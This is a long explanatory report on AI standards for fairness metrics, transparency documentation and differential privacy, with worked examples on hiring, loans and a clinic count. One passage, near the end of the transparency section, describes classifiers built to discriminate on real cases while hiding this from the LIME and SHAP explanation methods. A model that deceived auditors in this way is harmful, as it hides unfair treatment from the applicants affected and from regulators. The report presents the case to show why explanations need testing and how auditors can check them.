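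These clauses could produce opposite results for the hiring program. It would pass at a company that allowed a five-point gap in true and false positive rates, because it has no gap in either, but fail at one that allowed the same gap in predictive parity, where its gap is 22 points. The emphasis on correctness also favours measures based on errors, since a selection ratio of 0.53 doesn't by itself show that any decision was wrong. An organisation may still choose demographic parity, but the text gives it no particular reason to.

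The draft specification has two safeguards against choosing a fairness metric for convenience. It suggests using several metrics together to avoid "gaming". It also requires the organisation to declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must say whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. The clause does not require job applicants to be among them.

IEEE 7003 focuses on process. Under the standard, developers record their decisions about bias in a "bias profile", choose suitable validation data, and state the limits within which they have tested an algorithm. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes a separate, more technical IEEE project, P3198, as setting out fairness definitions, metrics and test cases. A common test procedure would make two companies' results comparable if they had chosen the same metric,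 but they could still choose different ones.

The European draft requires the most documentation from providers. Its drafters reviewed it at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026, and it opened for public comment in October. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes its main requirements. Providers must identify groups at risk, starting with the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk they must choose and justify a metric, and they must set their error tolerances before testing. The results go into a bias profile in the system's technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that no system can optimise every metric at once.

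Article 21 is a demanding starting point because it lists religion and property, two characteristics that Simson and colleagues found fairness researchers have hardly tested.

According to Napolitano, the draft also requires the provider to show through tests that a system is acceptable, rather than presuming it acceptable until someone proves otherwise. This makes a large difference when the test data are limited. Suppose the provider of the hiring program allows a gap of up to five percentage points between the groups' true positive rates, and its test finds a rate of exactly 80% in both. With 500 and 200 qualified people in the test, a standard 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −5.5 to +5.5 points. The provider would not have shown that the gap is within five points, and would need more data or a wider tolerance. If systems were presumed acceptable, a provider could pass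 almost any system by testing it on very few people.

All of this could change before the text is final. EN 18286, the quality management standard, completed its public enquiry at the end of January 2026, and the EU cited it in the Official Journal on October 14. If the bias standard moves at a similar pace, the EU could cite it in the second half of 2027.

### Unwanted by whom?

These documents use "bias" as a neutral term. Smith describes it as a systematic difference in the treatment of some objects, people or groups compared with others. A hiring program is meant to treat qualified applicants differently from unqualified ones, so the committees needed a word for the differences they object to, and chose "unwanted". The draft of TS 12791 doesn't include "unwanted bias" among its defined terms, which leaves open whose objection makes a bias unwanted.

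The scope of prEN 18283, as described in the abstract of DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged against what they have specified for the system. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer. The abstract does not mention job applicants.

The committee's supporters have paraphrased the scope differently. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which a European committee task group reviews, describes the draft as covering bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. Suppose a provider discovers that its program selects few people from group B, but keeps it because it is accurate. The bias is unintended because the provider never aimed at that result. It is harder to say whether the bias is unwanted,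 since the provider knowingly accepted it.

Facebook's job advertisements show why the wording could matter. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France the platform showed an advertisement for preschool teachers to an audience that was 93% women, and one for mechanics to an audience that was 6% women. The advertisers had not targeted either sex. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminatory in February 2025, and the French equalities regulator did so that October. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French decision and argued that its algorithms are meant to reach the people most interested, which it compared to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine. If a provider's specification were "show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond", the provider could argue that the skew was what it wanted.

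This argument might well fail. The abstract places the provider's wishes "in the context of the AI Act", and Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The draft also starts from the Charter's list of protected characteristics, which a provider cannot shorten in its specification. And the scope "includes" unwanted bias, so it may cover other things too. Still, a standard meant to provide legal certainty should not need this much interpretation. The drafters could remove most of the doubt by adding that bias is unwanted whenever it leads to prohibited discrimination, whatever the specification says.

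### Should the company decide?

In *Standardised bias* (July 2025), Peter Davis and Rebecca Schmidt object that the AI Act hands hard moral questions about bias to standards bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. A standards body could answer those questions on its own authority, which they think it arguably lacks, or seek agreement among parties with conflicting interests, which may be impossible. They add that the two documents the European committee had approved by then, a report on data governance and its adoption of TS 12791, avoid directly addressing what bias is and how to deal with it.

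The draft standard prEN 18283 avoids the dilemma by leaving the choice of metric to the provider, and Napolitano objects to this. People affected by a system have no right to know in advance which metric the provider chose, why, or how large a gap it considers acceptable. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. Someone excluded from a job by a badly chosen threshold will probably never find out, and so can't challenge it.

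The main reply is that no committee could choose well for every use. A hospital screening for cancer may care most about missed cases, which suggests comparing true positive rates between groups. In a search for benefit fraud, a false accusation can ruin an innocent family, so false positive rates matter more. If a judge or a bank officer reads a score as a probability, a given score should mean the same probability for everyone. Davis and Schmidt accept much of this. They warn that European standards could be too vague to be useful, or too prescriptive to suit different systems and social values. They also concede that criticising the legislature's choice is easier than finding an alternative.

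Product safety standards also normally let manufacturers set their own tolerances. The related European draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels, according to *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry from the Greek standards body ELOT. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, takes the same approach.

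The comparison with medical devices is imperfect. A faulty device tends to injure people, and doctors can report the injuries, but a rejected applicant sees only one rejection and cannot tell how the program treated everyone else. In addition, nobody had previously used European harmonised standards to attest to compliance with fundamental rights, as Gornet and Maxwell (2024) note in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*.

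Differences in context are a strong reason not to require one metric for all AI systems, but a much weaker reason to let the provider choose, because a regulator or specialist committee could also take context into account. In early 2026, SC 42 members were voting on a proposed specification for bias in AI used by healthcare organisations. According to ETUC, it covers both lower accuracy for some groups and unequal effects on them. A document limited to one sector could plausibly name a default metric and require reasons for departing from it.

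India has tried a more prescriptive approach. The fairness standard from its Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body, uses a questionnaire to assess the risk of bias, then sets thresholds for unfair bias and explains how to test for it. It combines several metrics into a single Fairness Score. Agarwal and Nene consider this a comprehensive measure, though Agarwal helped to devise it and works for the Indian telecommunications department. A single number makes systems easy to compare and certify. But the hiring program passes equalised odds and fails demographic parity, and any formula that combines the two has to give each a weight. Choosing those weights is a value judgement, which fewer people will notice when it is part of a formula.

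New York City's bias audit law does roughly the reverse, by fixing the metric and requiring publication but setting no threshold.

The European draft could require providers to report the full set of metrics without settling the philosophical question. Under its current terms, the provider of the hiring program could choose equality of opportunity, give a respectable reason and report a gap of zero. The authorities might never see the ratio of 0.53 or the 22-point gap in predictive parity. These figures all come from the same four counts in each group, so a provider that had chosen its main metric could report the rest with almost no extra work. Full reporting would also weaken the incentive to try several metrics privately and then choose one that the system passes, which a provider can do even if it has to fix its tolerances before the official test.

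Publication would help the public, but authorities with access to the documentation would still need some idea of how large a gap is too large. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide from the European network of equality bodies, lists ambiguous thresholds among the open challenges for its members. If each provider sets and justifies its own tolerance, an investigator can check whether the provider kept to it, but the standard offers little basis for finding that the tolerance was too generous.

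### Language models and agents

All the metrics above require decisions that can be counted and knowledge of which group each person belongs to. Those based on errors also require a correct answer to compare each decision with. When an employer uses a language model to accept or reject applications, all three may be available, and the calculations are the same as for any other program. Much of the use of language models doesn't meet these requirements. If a model helps an applicant write a cover letter, there is no yes-or-no decision to count and no single correct letter, and the provider usually doesn't know the applicant's sex or ethnicity.

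TS 12791 largely leaves this problem out. Its scope is limited to sorting cases into classes and predicting numbers, and the final draft has one sentence on testing generative systems for bias. That sentence names three benchmarks: BBQ, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks information; Winogender, which checks whether it guesses a person's gender from their occupation; and RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often it continues a text offensively. These date from 2018 to 2021, so they may be in current models' training data. The sentence also recommends vague prompts, such as the single word "leader", to see what sort of person the model describes.

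Its other suggestion is the counterfactual prompt, in which a tester changes only the information about a person's group and checks whether the output changes. For example, a tester might submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name. The tester doesn't need to know a correct answer, so the method works for letters and summaries as well as decisions. But it can't replace group metrics. A model whose output didn't depend on names could still select 45% of one group and 24% of the other because of differences in schooling or work history, and the test wouldn't detect this gap.

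Disparities can compound when an agent carries out a series of steps on its own. For example, an agent might search for candidates, decide whom to contact and then pick people for interview. If members of group B get through each step at 90% of group A's rate, every step passes the four-fifths rule. But over the three steps the ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, which is below four-fifths, so the process as a whole fails. An employer that measured only the last step would miss this, because its figures would leave out people the agent never found or contacted.

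Work on standards for these systems is at an early stage. SC 42's members have approved a project on evaluating language models, ISO/IEC 26200, and ETUC lists test methods and ways of reducing bias among the project's planned contents. Work is under way in India to extend the fairness standard from tables of data to text, images and language models. Agarwal and Nene also describe an ITU draft on the quality of conversational AI, which lists the Indian Fairness Score among its metrics.

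The published scope of prEN 18283 covers bias from data and from the design of algorithms, which is broad enough to include language models and agents, though it mentions neither. The draft's testing rules may suit them less well. According to Napolitano, the draft requires providers to test both the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. Output and outcome are often close for a program that scores applications, but when an agent works through many small steps, the bias may be large enough to see only in the outcome.

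## How did transparency become a set of required documents?

The European draft on bias requires a provider to record its choice of fairness metric in a file that only the provider and the authorities see. An inspector would call that transparency, but a rejected job applicant probably would not. The word covers at least four practices, each useful to different people. Suppose a company sells banks a program that scores loan applications:

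- Documentation describes the program in general: what it is for, what data trained it and how well it works. It helps a bank decide whether to buy the program, and helps auditors and regulators check it.
- An explanation gives the reasons for one decision. It is for the applicant whose loan the bank refused, and for the bank employee who has to defend the refusal.
- A log records what the program did and when. Investigators need it after something goes wrong, and the bank and the provider use it to monitor the program.
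- A disclosure tells people that they are dealing with a machine, for example when the bank's chatbot answers their questions.

Doing one of these well does little for the others. Excellent documentation would not show a refused applicant what to change, and a full log would be little help to a bank comparing two products. CEN/CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), the European adoption of an international standard, defines transparency as making appropriate information about a system available to relevant stakeholders. All four practices fit that definition, and whoever applies it must largely decide which information is "appropriate" and which stakeholders are "relevant".

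### From research templates to a draft standard

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. The people who build a dataset answer questions about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses to avoid. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others followed in 2019 with "model cards", short documents that state what a model is for and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. Several other teams had their own templates. Raji and Yang (2019) noted in *ABOUT ML* that these ranged from a single page to more than ten, and that every team wanting to document a system had to work out for itself what to include.

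ABOUT ML was an attempt to merge the templates into a shared practice. It was run by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose partners include companies, universities and civil society groups, and was modelled on the bodies that write internet standards. A steering committee of 30 people would approve drafts by "rough consensus" after public comment. Separate panels would collect the views of people who are affected by technology policy but rarely consulted on it, because Raji and Yang had found that they were missing from the earlier research. The *ABOUT ML Reference Document* compiles the questions from six research templates, including datasheets and model cards, and suggests headings for documenting datasets and models. It offers these as recommendations, on the grounds that there was no consensus about what developers need to disclose or which documentation practices work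 best.

The links up to this point are well documented. Deborah Raji also co-wrote the model cards paper, and the reference document names the templates it drew on. The links to formal standards are harder to establish. The best evidence is AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC DIS 12792*, which reproduces the stated purpose of the project that became the international standard. The proposal suggested annexes with a form for each kind of reader, and gave Google's model cards, IBM's FactSheets and Microsoft's Transparency Notes as comparable forms. The published standard has an annex of example templates.

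The people behind the project therefore knew about model cards and thought of them as similar to what they were writing, but this does not show that any particular clause came from a model card. The evidence for a link to datasheets is weaker. The standard's section on datasets covers provenance, preparation, limitations and maintenance, much as a datasheet does, but there may be few sensible ways to describe a dataset. Any influence of ABOUT ML is also inferred from similar aims and headings.

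NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) justifies a new standard partly by citing the many research templates "that are not clearly aligned", a problem ABOUT ML had set out to solve six years earlier. NIST is responding with a "zero draft", a text that it writes with public input and then hands to a standards committee. A version published in July 2026, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), has one template for datasets and another for models. NIST took comments until September 16 and plans to submit the final text to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42.

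This draft draws more explicitly on research, because NIST tried to limit the templates to items with clear support in the literature and from the people it consulted. The draft covers models but not whole AI systems, because NIST found too little research on documenting systems to base a standard on. It also excludes steps that process a model's output, so documentation of the loan program could describe how the model calculates a score but omit the cut-off below which the bank refuses a loan.

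### Four texts and their status

The zero draft is not yet a standard. Four other texts are further along or already in use, and they differ in how much they require:

| Text | Subject | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Types of information about AI systems | Little: it lists items to consider | Published in November 2025 |
| IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency for each audience | Whatever goes with the levels an organisation chooses | Published in 2022 |
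| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Automatic records of events | Draft |
| EU Model Documentation Form | General-purpose AI models | A completed form, from companies that commit to it | In use since 2025 |

ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy, or organised list, of things one might disclose, sorted into four levels: the system's social and environmental context, the system itself, the models inside it, and the datasets. Somebody documenting a product can refer to a component's existing documentation instead of rewriting it. The standard describes its items as useful in at least some cases, and lets an organisation weigh the costs and benefits of disclosing each one. It is therefore better suited to providing a shared vocabulary than to catching a company that discloses too little. ISO (2025) sells the standard for 181 Swiss francs. CEN and CENELEC adopted it without changes, and their members had until May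 2026 to make it a national standard.

IEEE 7001 grades the transparency of autonomous systems, from robots to decision software, instead of listing topics. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, level 1 means something like a manual. At level 3 they can ask the system why it just did something, at level 4 they can ask what it would do in a given situation, and at level 5 the system explains its behaviour continuously. The standard covers explanations and logs as well as documentation. The organisation decides which level suits each audience, so a claim to follow IEEE 7001 means little unless it states the levels.

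The European draft used to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in Part 1, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards body. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed transparency and human oversight as Part 3. In August, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) announced the German public enquiry on Part 3, which by then covered only human oversight. Transparency is now Part 2 of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* and is at an earlier stage than the other two parts.

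Part 1 now covers only logging. According to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it went out for public enquiry on May 28, 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. Its language is much firmer than that of ISO/IEC 12792. A system "shall" be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people spot situations in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, notice substantial changes to it, and monitor it in use. They should also let an authority check whether the system was still the version the provider had put on the market, and whether it was operating within its intended purpose.

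The Model Documentation Form is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks. Companies use the form to record a model's architecture and size, distribution and licensing, acceptable uses, training process and data, and computing power and energy use. The form specifies who receives each item. Companies that build products on the model receive the information they need to do so, while the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request more, including the energy figures. The code encourages companies to consider publishing the information but does not require it.

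Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not include the form. Both companies must still meet the AI Act's documentation duties, but have to show in some other way that they do.

### One loan program, two sets of questions

A loan-scoring program trained only on repayment records is not a general-purpose model, so the EU form would not apply to it. (If the provider had built the program on a language model, the form would cover that underlying model.) The EU AI Act does treat programs that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which makes logging relevant. The table compares what ISO/IEC 12792 and prEN 18229-1 offer someone with questions about the program:

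| Question | ISO/IEC 12792 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the program for? | Intended purposes, recommended uses and uses to avoid | Logs that help to check whether it kept to its intended purpose |
| Where did the training data come from? | Data provenance and preparation | No equivalent |
| How accurate is it? | Validation methods, performance and correctness | Changes in accuracy, as possible events to log |
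| Could it treat some groups unfairly? | Biases and limitations of the data | Events that help to analyse risks to fundamental rights |
| Has it changed since the bank bought it? | How the provider manages configurations, and whether the system changes by itself | Events that may indicate a substantial modification |
| What records exist? | A description of logging and storage | The records themselves, with rules on keeping and protecting them |
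| Why did the bank refuse this applicant? | A general account of the inputs and algorithm | An account of how the system was working, not necessarily a reason |

The two texts complement each other. With documentation alone, the bank would know how accurate the program was when the provider tested it, but might not notice that accuracy had fallen during a recession. A log could show that fall, but not that the provider had trained the program on borrowers from a decade of cheap credit.

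Neither is much use to a refused applicant, who has to rely on other laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. For certain decisions, Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The draft also gives the provider a good deal of discretion over the log, because the provider evaluates the possible harms and determines how much traceability the system needs. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A refused loan may cause irreversible harm even if the applicant can apply elsewhere, because a family may permanently lose the house it was trying to buy.

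### How little a document can contain

Unlike ISO/IEC 12792, NIST's zero draft sets a minimum for what a public document must contain, though a low one. Of the 15 main fields in its two basic templates, two are required, three are recommended and ten are optional. The required fields only have to identify the dataset or model. The earlier outline proposed that organisations "should" provide every field, so the rules on content have loosened, although the rules on putting information under the right heading are now stricter.

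The draft also has a more detailed default version, which organisations can choose to follow. It would normally require the provider of the loan program to publish little more than the program's name, a short description, the licence terms and a version number for the document. It recommends publishing accuracy results, but makes results broken down by group optional. A provider could follow this version and leave out the figures that would reveal the kinds of unfairness described in the previous section.

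Amironesei and Dunietz reasonably defend the template on the grounds that it has to work for astronomical images as well as loan applications. Anyone can write a "profile" that makes more fields compulsory in a particular sector, and a certification scheme can require the recommended ones. A profile for lending could require error rates by group. But until someone writes that profile and lenders adopt it, readers will learn very little about a model from a statement that a document "conforms to the template".

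### What companies disclose in practice

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have run since 2023. They check each company that builds foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) against 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses the sources of its training data, and its score is the number it meets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, came out in December 2025. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 (Stanford University, 2025).

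The fall does not necessarily mean companies became more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and made several others harder to satisfy, so that companies would get credit only for useful disclosures. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the index, and two of these, xAI and Midjourney, had the lowest scores, at 14 each. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 45, so they account for roughly five points of the 18-point fall. Measuring the rest of the change properly would require scoring the same companies in both years on the same indicators.

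The differences between companies within the 2025 edition are more informative, because the researchers scored them all on the same criteria. IBM scored 95. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives. The 13 companies disclosed almost nothing about the environmental or social effects of their models.

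Smaller developers mostly publish model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 of these cards in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. This is unhelpful for a bank, which needs to know where a model fails more than how it was trained. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that adding them was moderately associated with more downloads. If better cards attract users, developers benefit from writing them. The cards are now a few years old, so practice may have changed.

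Both studies measure whether information is present. A company could score well on the index with statements that are false or that nobody reads.

### Are the documents worth having?

Even an accurate, complete document may not help anyone. A bank employee who receives 60 pages about the loan program may read none of them, and a shorter version may omit the one limitation that matters. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge this trade-off and suggest separate versions for different readers, which would mean more work for the provider. Long documents are also harder to keep up to date, which matters if the provider retrains the program every few months.

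Supporters reply that writing the document is valuable in itself. Raji and Yang argue that it makes developers think about risks at each stage of their work. Amironesei and Dunietz give the example of a company that discovers, while documenting a dataset, that it has not removed enough personal details. The company would benefit even if it then threw the document away. This is plausible if developers write as they work, but if someone fills in the template the day before release, it is too late to choose different data. Neither work measures how often documentation changes a decision, so the benefit is still a hypothesis.

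Companies also object that disclosure exposes trade secrets and helps attackers. The loan program's exact scoring rules would be useful to a competitor, and to an applicant who wanted to move borrowed money into a savings account on the right day. ISO/IEC 12792 accepts that releasing proprietary source code is inappropriate and that publishing data labellers' pay could invade their privacy. NIST's draft goes further and recommends leaving out proprietary information in general, which gives a reluctant company a broad excuse not to disclose.

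One solution is to give different people different amounts of information, as the EU form does. An authority can examine details that a competitor never sees, although the public has to trust the authority to examine them. IBM's score is also evidence that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business, but IBM releases many of its models for anyone to download, so it may have less to lose than a company that sells access to a secret model. The objection is strongest for source code and detailed training methods, and much weaker for error rates by group, because a competitor gains little from learning that the loan program makes more mistakes about young borrowers.

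Explanations of single decisions have a different problem, which is that they can be true and still mislead. Suppose the program approves a loan only if the applicant has at least £5,000 in savings and debts below 40% of their income. An applicant with £6,000 in savings and debts at 50% of their income is refused and told that their debts are too high. They use £3,000 of their savings to cut their debts to 39%, apply again, and are refused again because their savings are now too low.

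A dishonest provider could also design a model to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues studied two popular methods that explain a model by feeding it slightly altered cases and observing how its output changes. They built classifiers that discriminated on real cases but did not discriminate when the input looked like one of these artificial cases. In tests that included German credit data, the explanations pointed to harmless features and hid the discrimination.

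These are good reasons to test explanations before relying on them. The provider could state a complete set of changes that would lead to approval, such as "debts below 40% with savings still above £5,000", and the bank could check this by running the altered application through the program. For a decision like this, the provider could also use a model simple enough for people to read, such as a table of points for income, debts and savings. An auditor who suspected deception could compare the program's explanations with its logged decisions on real applicants, because the trick in Slack's experiment doesn't change those decisions.

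## Did a mathematical definition make privacy easier to standardise?

A mathematical definition made privacy somewhat easier to standardise. Privacy researchers largely agree on differential privacy as the measure, while fairness researchers have not agreed on what to measure. But the limit that differential privacy sets on what a result reveals can be so loose that it protects nobody, so someone still has to decide how strict the limit should be.

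The older approach to privacy is to remove names, addresses and other identifying details. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney took medical records de-identified in this way and matched them to public voter registrations by sex, zip code and date of birth. One of the patients she identified was William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), the public draft of a NIST guide, cites her finding that these three details single out 87% of Americans. It is very hard to know in advance which details will identify someone. Differential privacy avoids this problem by treating every detail as identifying.

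### The definition and its cost in accuracy

Suppose an addiction clinic publishes how many patients it treated last month. An observer knows 40 of them and suspects that a neighbour was the 41st. If the clinic publishes the exact number, the observer will know whether that suspicion is right. Under differential privacy, the clinic adds random noise to the number, so that any result it might publish is almost equally likely whether or not the neighbour was treated.

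In symbols, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a number the organisation chooses. A result can therefore multiply an observer's odds by e^ε at most. An observer who starts with probability p that the neighbour is in the data can end with no more than

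p × e^ε ÷ (p × e^ε + 1 − p)

The usual way to protect a count is to add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues, 2023) gives the distribution's scale as Δf/ε, where Δf is the most that one person can change the answer. One patient changes the clinic's count by one, so the scale is 1/ε. If the true count is c, the probability density of publishing x is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x − c|). Changing c from 40 to 41 changes |x − c| by at most one, so it changes the density by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

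The table shows what three values of epsilon mean for the observer and for the accuracy of the count:

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 10% | Error in the count, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | Within 30 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% | Within 3 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% | Within 0.3 |

The percentages are upper limits. With ε at 1, an observer who starts at even odds reaches 73.1% if the clinic publishes 41 or more, but learns nothing if it publishes 40.5. *Ask the Experts* (2026), an article in *The Survey Statistician*, describes the same limit in terms of a statistical test. If a test for whether someone is in the data wrongly flags 5% of the people who are not, it can correctly flag at most e^ε × 5% of those who are. That is 13.6% when ε is 1, but more than 100% when ε is 10, so at that value the formula sets no limit on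 the test.

The amount of noise doesn't depend on the size of the count. An error of 30 would make the clinic's figure useless, but would hardly matter in a national total of 40,000.

### What the definition leaves open

The definition does not determine which epsilon is acceptable. Near and Darais report a consensus that 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but say that the effect of values between 1 and 20, which many organisations use, depends heavily on the situation. *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) reviews 140 deployments. The median epsilon was 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profit organisations. The median in academic research was 0.1. Organisations chose their values for reasons that included regulation, common practice and the accuracy they wanted, and some chose arbitrarily.

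Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, argues that the difficulty of setting ε is not a good reason to prefer other methods, and that presenting it as one steers decision-makers towards unsafe choices. This seems right as far as it goes. Whoever released the governor's medical records also risked patients' privacy, but had no measure of how large the risk was.

In differential privacy, an epsilon means little without the unit it protects. If a clinic's database has one row per visit and the clinic protects each row, an observer can't tell whether a particular visit took place, but may still work out that a neighbour comes twice a week. If each visit is protected at an epsilon of 1, the guarantee for a patient with twenty visits can weaken to an epsilon of 20. Near and Darais consider the unit more important than epsilon in many ways, and recommend protecting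 everything a person contributes by default. The clinic could do this by capping the rows per patient and increasing the noise in proportion to the cap.

Google once shared data on urban travel with researchers at an epsilon of 0.66, which sounds strict. But that figure applied only to whether a person had travelled between two particular areas, each of about 1.3 square kilometres, in one week. The resulting paper did not make this explicit, and a published clarification followed after other researchers pointed out the problem. Damien Desfontaines includes the case in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* on his blog, "Ted is writing things".

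Losses also add up when an organisation uses the same data again. Ten analyses at an epsilon of 0.1 each have a total of at most 1. If the clinic publishes its count every month at an epsilon of 1, the total for someone who is a patient all year can reach 12. LinkedIn lets marketers query data on its users at an epsilon of 0.15 per query, but its monthly cap allows each analyst a total of 34.9. Simple addition can overstate the loss, and researchers have methods that give tighter totals.

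A correct proof doesn't help if the software does something else. Suppose the clinic breaks its count down by home town, and its database lists only towns with at least one patient. If a village of twelve people appears in the list, at least one of them must be a patient, however much noise the clinic added to the number. The clinic has to set the list of towns in advance and include towns with a true count of zero. Near and Darais compare this kind of programming to cryptography, which is also easy to get wrong, and recommend well-tested libraries.

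People can also get the arithmetic wrong. The epsilon calculated for a project to share smart-meter data from the energy company OhmConnect was 0.843, but Desfontaines found that the correct formula gives 4.72. With that value, the observer can go from even odds to up to 99% certainty, rather than 70%.

Many organisations use a looser version of the definition, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality. If δ is too large, the guarantee is worthless, because a procedure that publishes the full record of one random person out of n can satisfy the definition when δ is more than 1/n. Delta also makes epsilons harder to compare. In an example from Near and Darais, the same guarantee has an epsilon of 1.45 if δ is 10⁻² and 4.39 if δ is 10⁻²⁰. A company could make its protection look stronger by reporting only the 1.45, so Near and Darais recommend publishing the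 original parameters as well.

### From guidance to a standard

Near and Darais released the draft in December 2023, in response to a presidential order on AI. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final version in March 2025 as NIST Special Publication 800-226. The guide is for people who have to evaluate claims about differential privacy, such as a manager whose software supplier promises that nobody can identify customers. The draft arranges what they should check in a pyramid, with epsilon and the unit at the top. These depend on the layers below, which include correct algorithms, security, access control and how the organisation collects the data.

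The guide doesn't set a maximum epsilon. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote it, said in NIST's announcement that there was no simple answer to balancing privacy and usefulness, and that organisations had to decide each time. The draft was meant as a first step towards a standard. The draft proposed that such a standard should prescribe settings or solutions for every hazard in the guide, which would let certifiers check products on behalf of buyers who can't follow the mathematics.

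Until someone writes that standard, engineers mostly have other organisations' choices to go by. These examples come from Desfontaines's list:

| Deployment | ε | What it protects | Highest certainty from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | 0.2 | A user | 55% |
| Wikimedia, page views since February 2023 | 0.72 | A user's activity on one day | 67% |
| Google, mobility reports in the pandemic | 2.64 | A user's activity on one day | 93% |
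| Apple, emoji suggestions | 4 | A user's activity on one day | 98% |
| US Census Bureau, map of homes and workplaces | 8.6 | A person | 99.98% |
| Israel's Ministry of Health, births in 2014 | 9.98 | A birth | 99.995% |
| US Census Bureau, 2020 redistricting data | About 13.6 | A person | Over 99.999% |

The last column leaves out δ. The Census Bureau states its budget as ρ = 2.63, using another variant of the definition, so the final row shows a converted value. When δ is 10⁻⁵, the formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)) gives an ε of about 13.6.

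The rows are hard to rank even with all the parameters published. Google's limit applies to one day, so a week's activity could add up to an epsilon of 18.5, while Microsoft's covers everything about a user in that dataset. Apple adds the noise on each phone, so its epsilon limits what Apple itself can learn. The Census Bureau holds the exact answers and adds noise before publication, so the noise protects people only from those who see the published results. The certainties are also calculated for an observer who already knows nearly everything else in the data, and a real attacker would usually learn less.

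In 2019 Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public registry of the epsilon values that organisations choose. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, a draft NIST report, that the few values in blogs and shared spreadsheets are already becoming "de facto benchmarks". Their registry would also record the reasons for each choice, and Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* announced a public version. Altman and colleagues hope that comparison will push organisations towards stronger protection. But a company with an epsilon of 3 could weaken its protection after seeing that governments often use 6. The values most common in a registry may also not protect privacy adequately.

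### The ISO and IEC documents

The main international documents on privacy do a different job from limiting epsilon:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 20889 | Terms for de-identification and a classification of techniques | Published in 2018 |
| ISO/IEC 27559 | A framework for reducing the risk of re-identification | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 27701 | Requirements for managing personal data in an organisation | New edition in October 2025 |
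| ISO/IEC 29151 | Controls for protecting personal data | New edition in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | Guidance on privacy in AI systems | Final draft registered in July 2026 |

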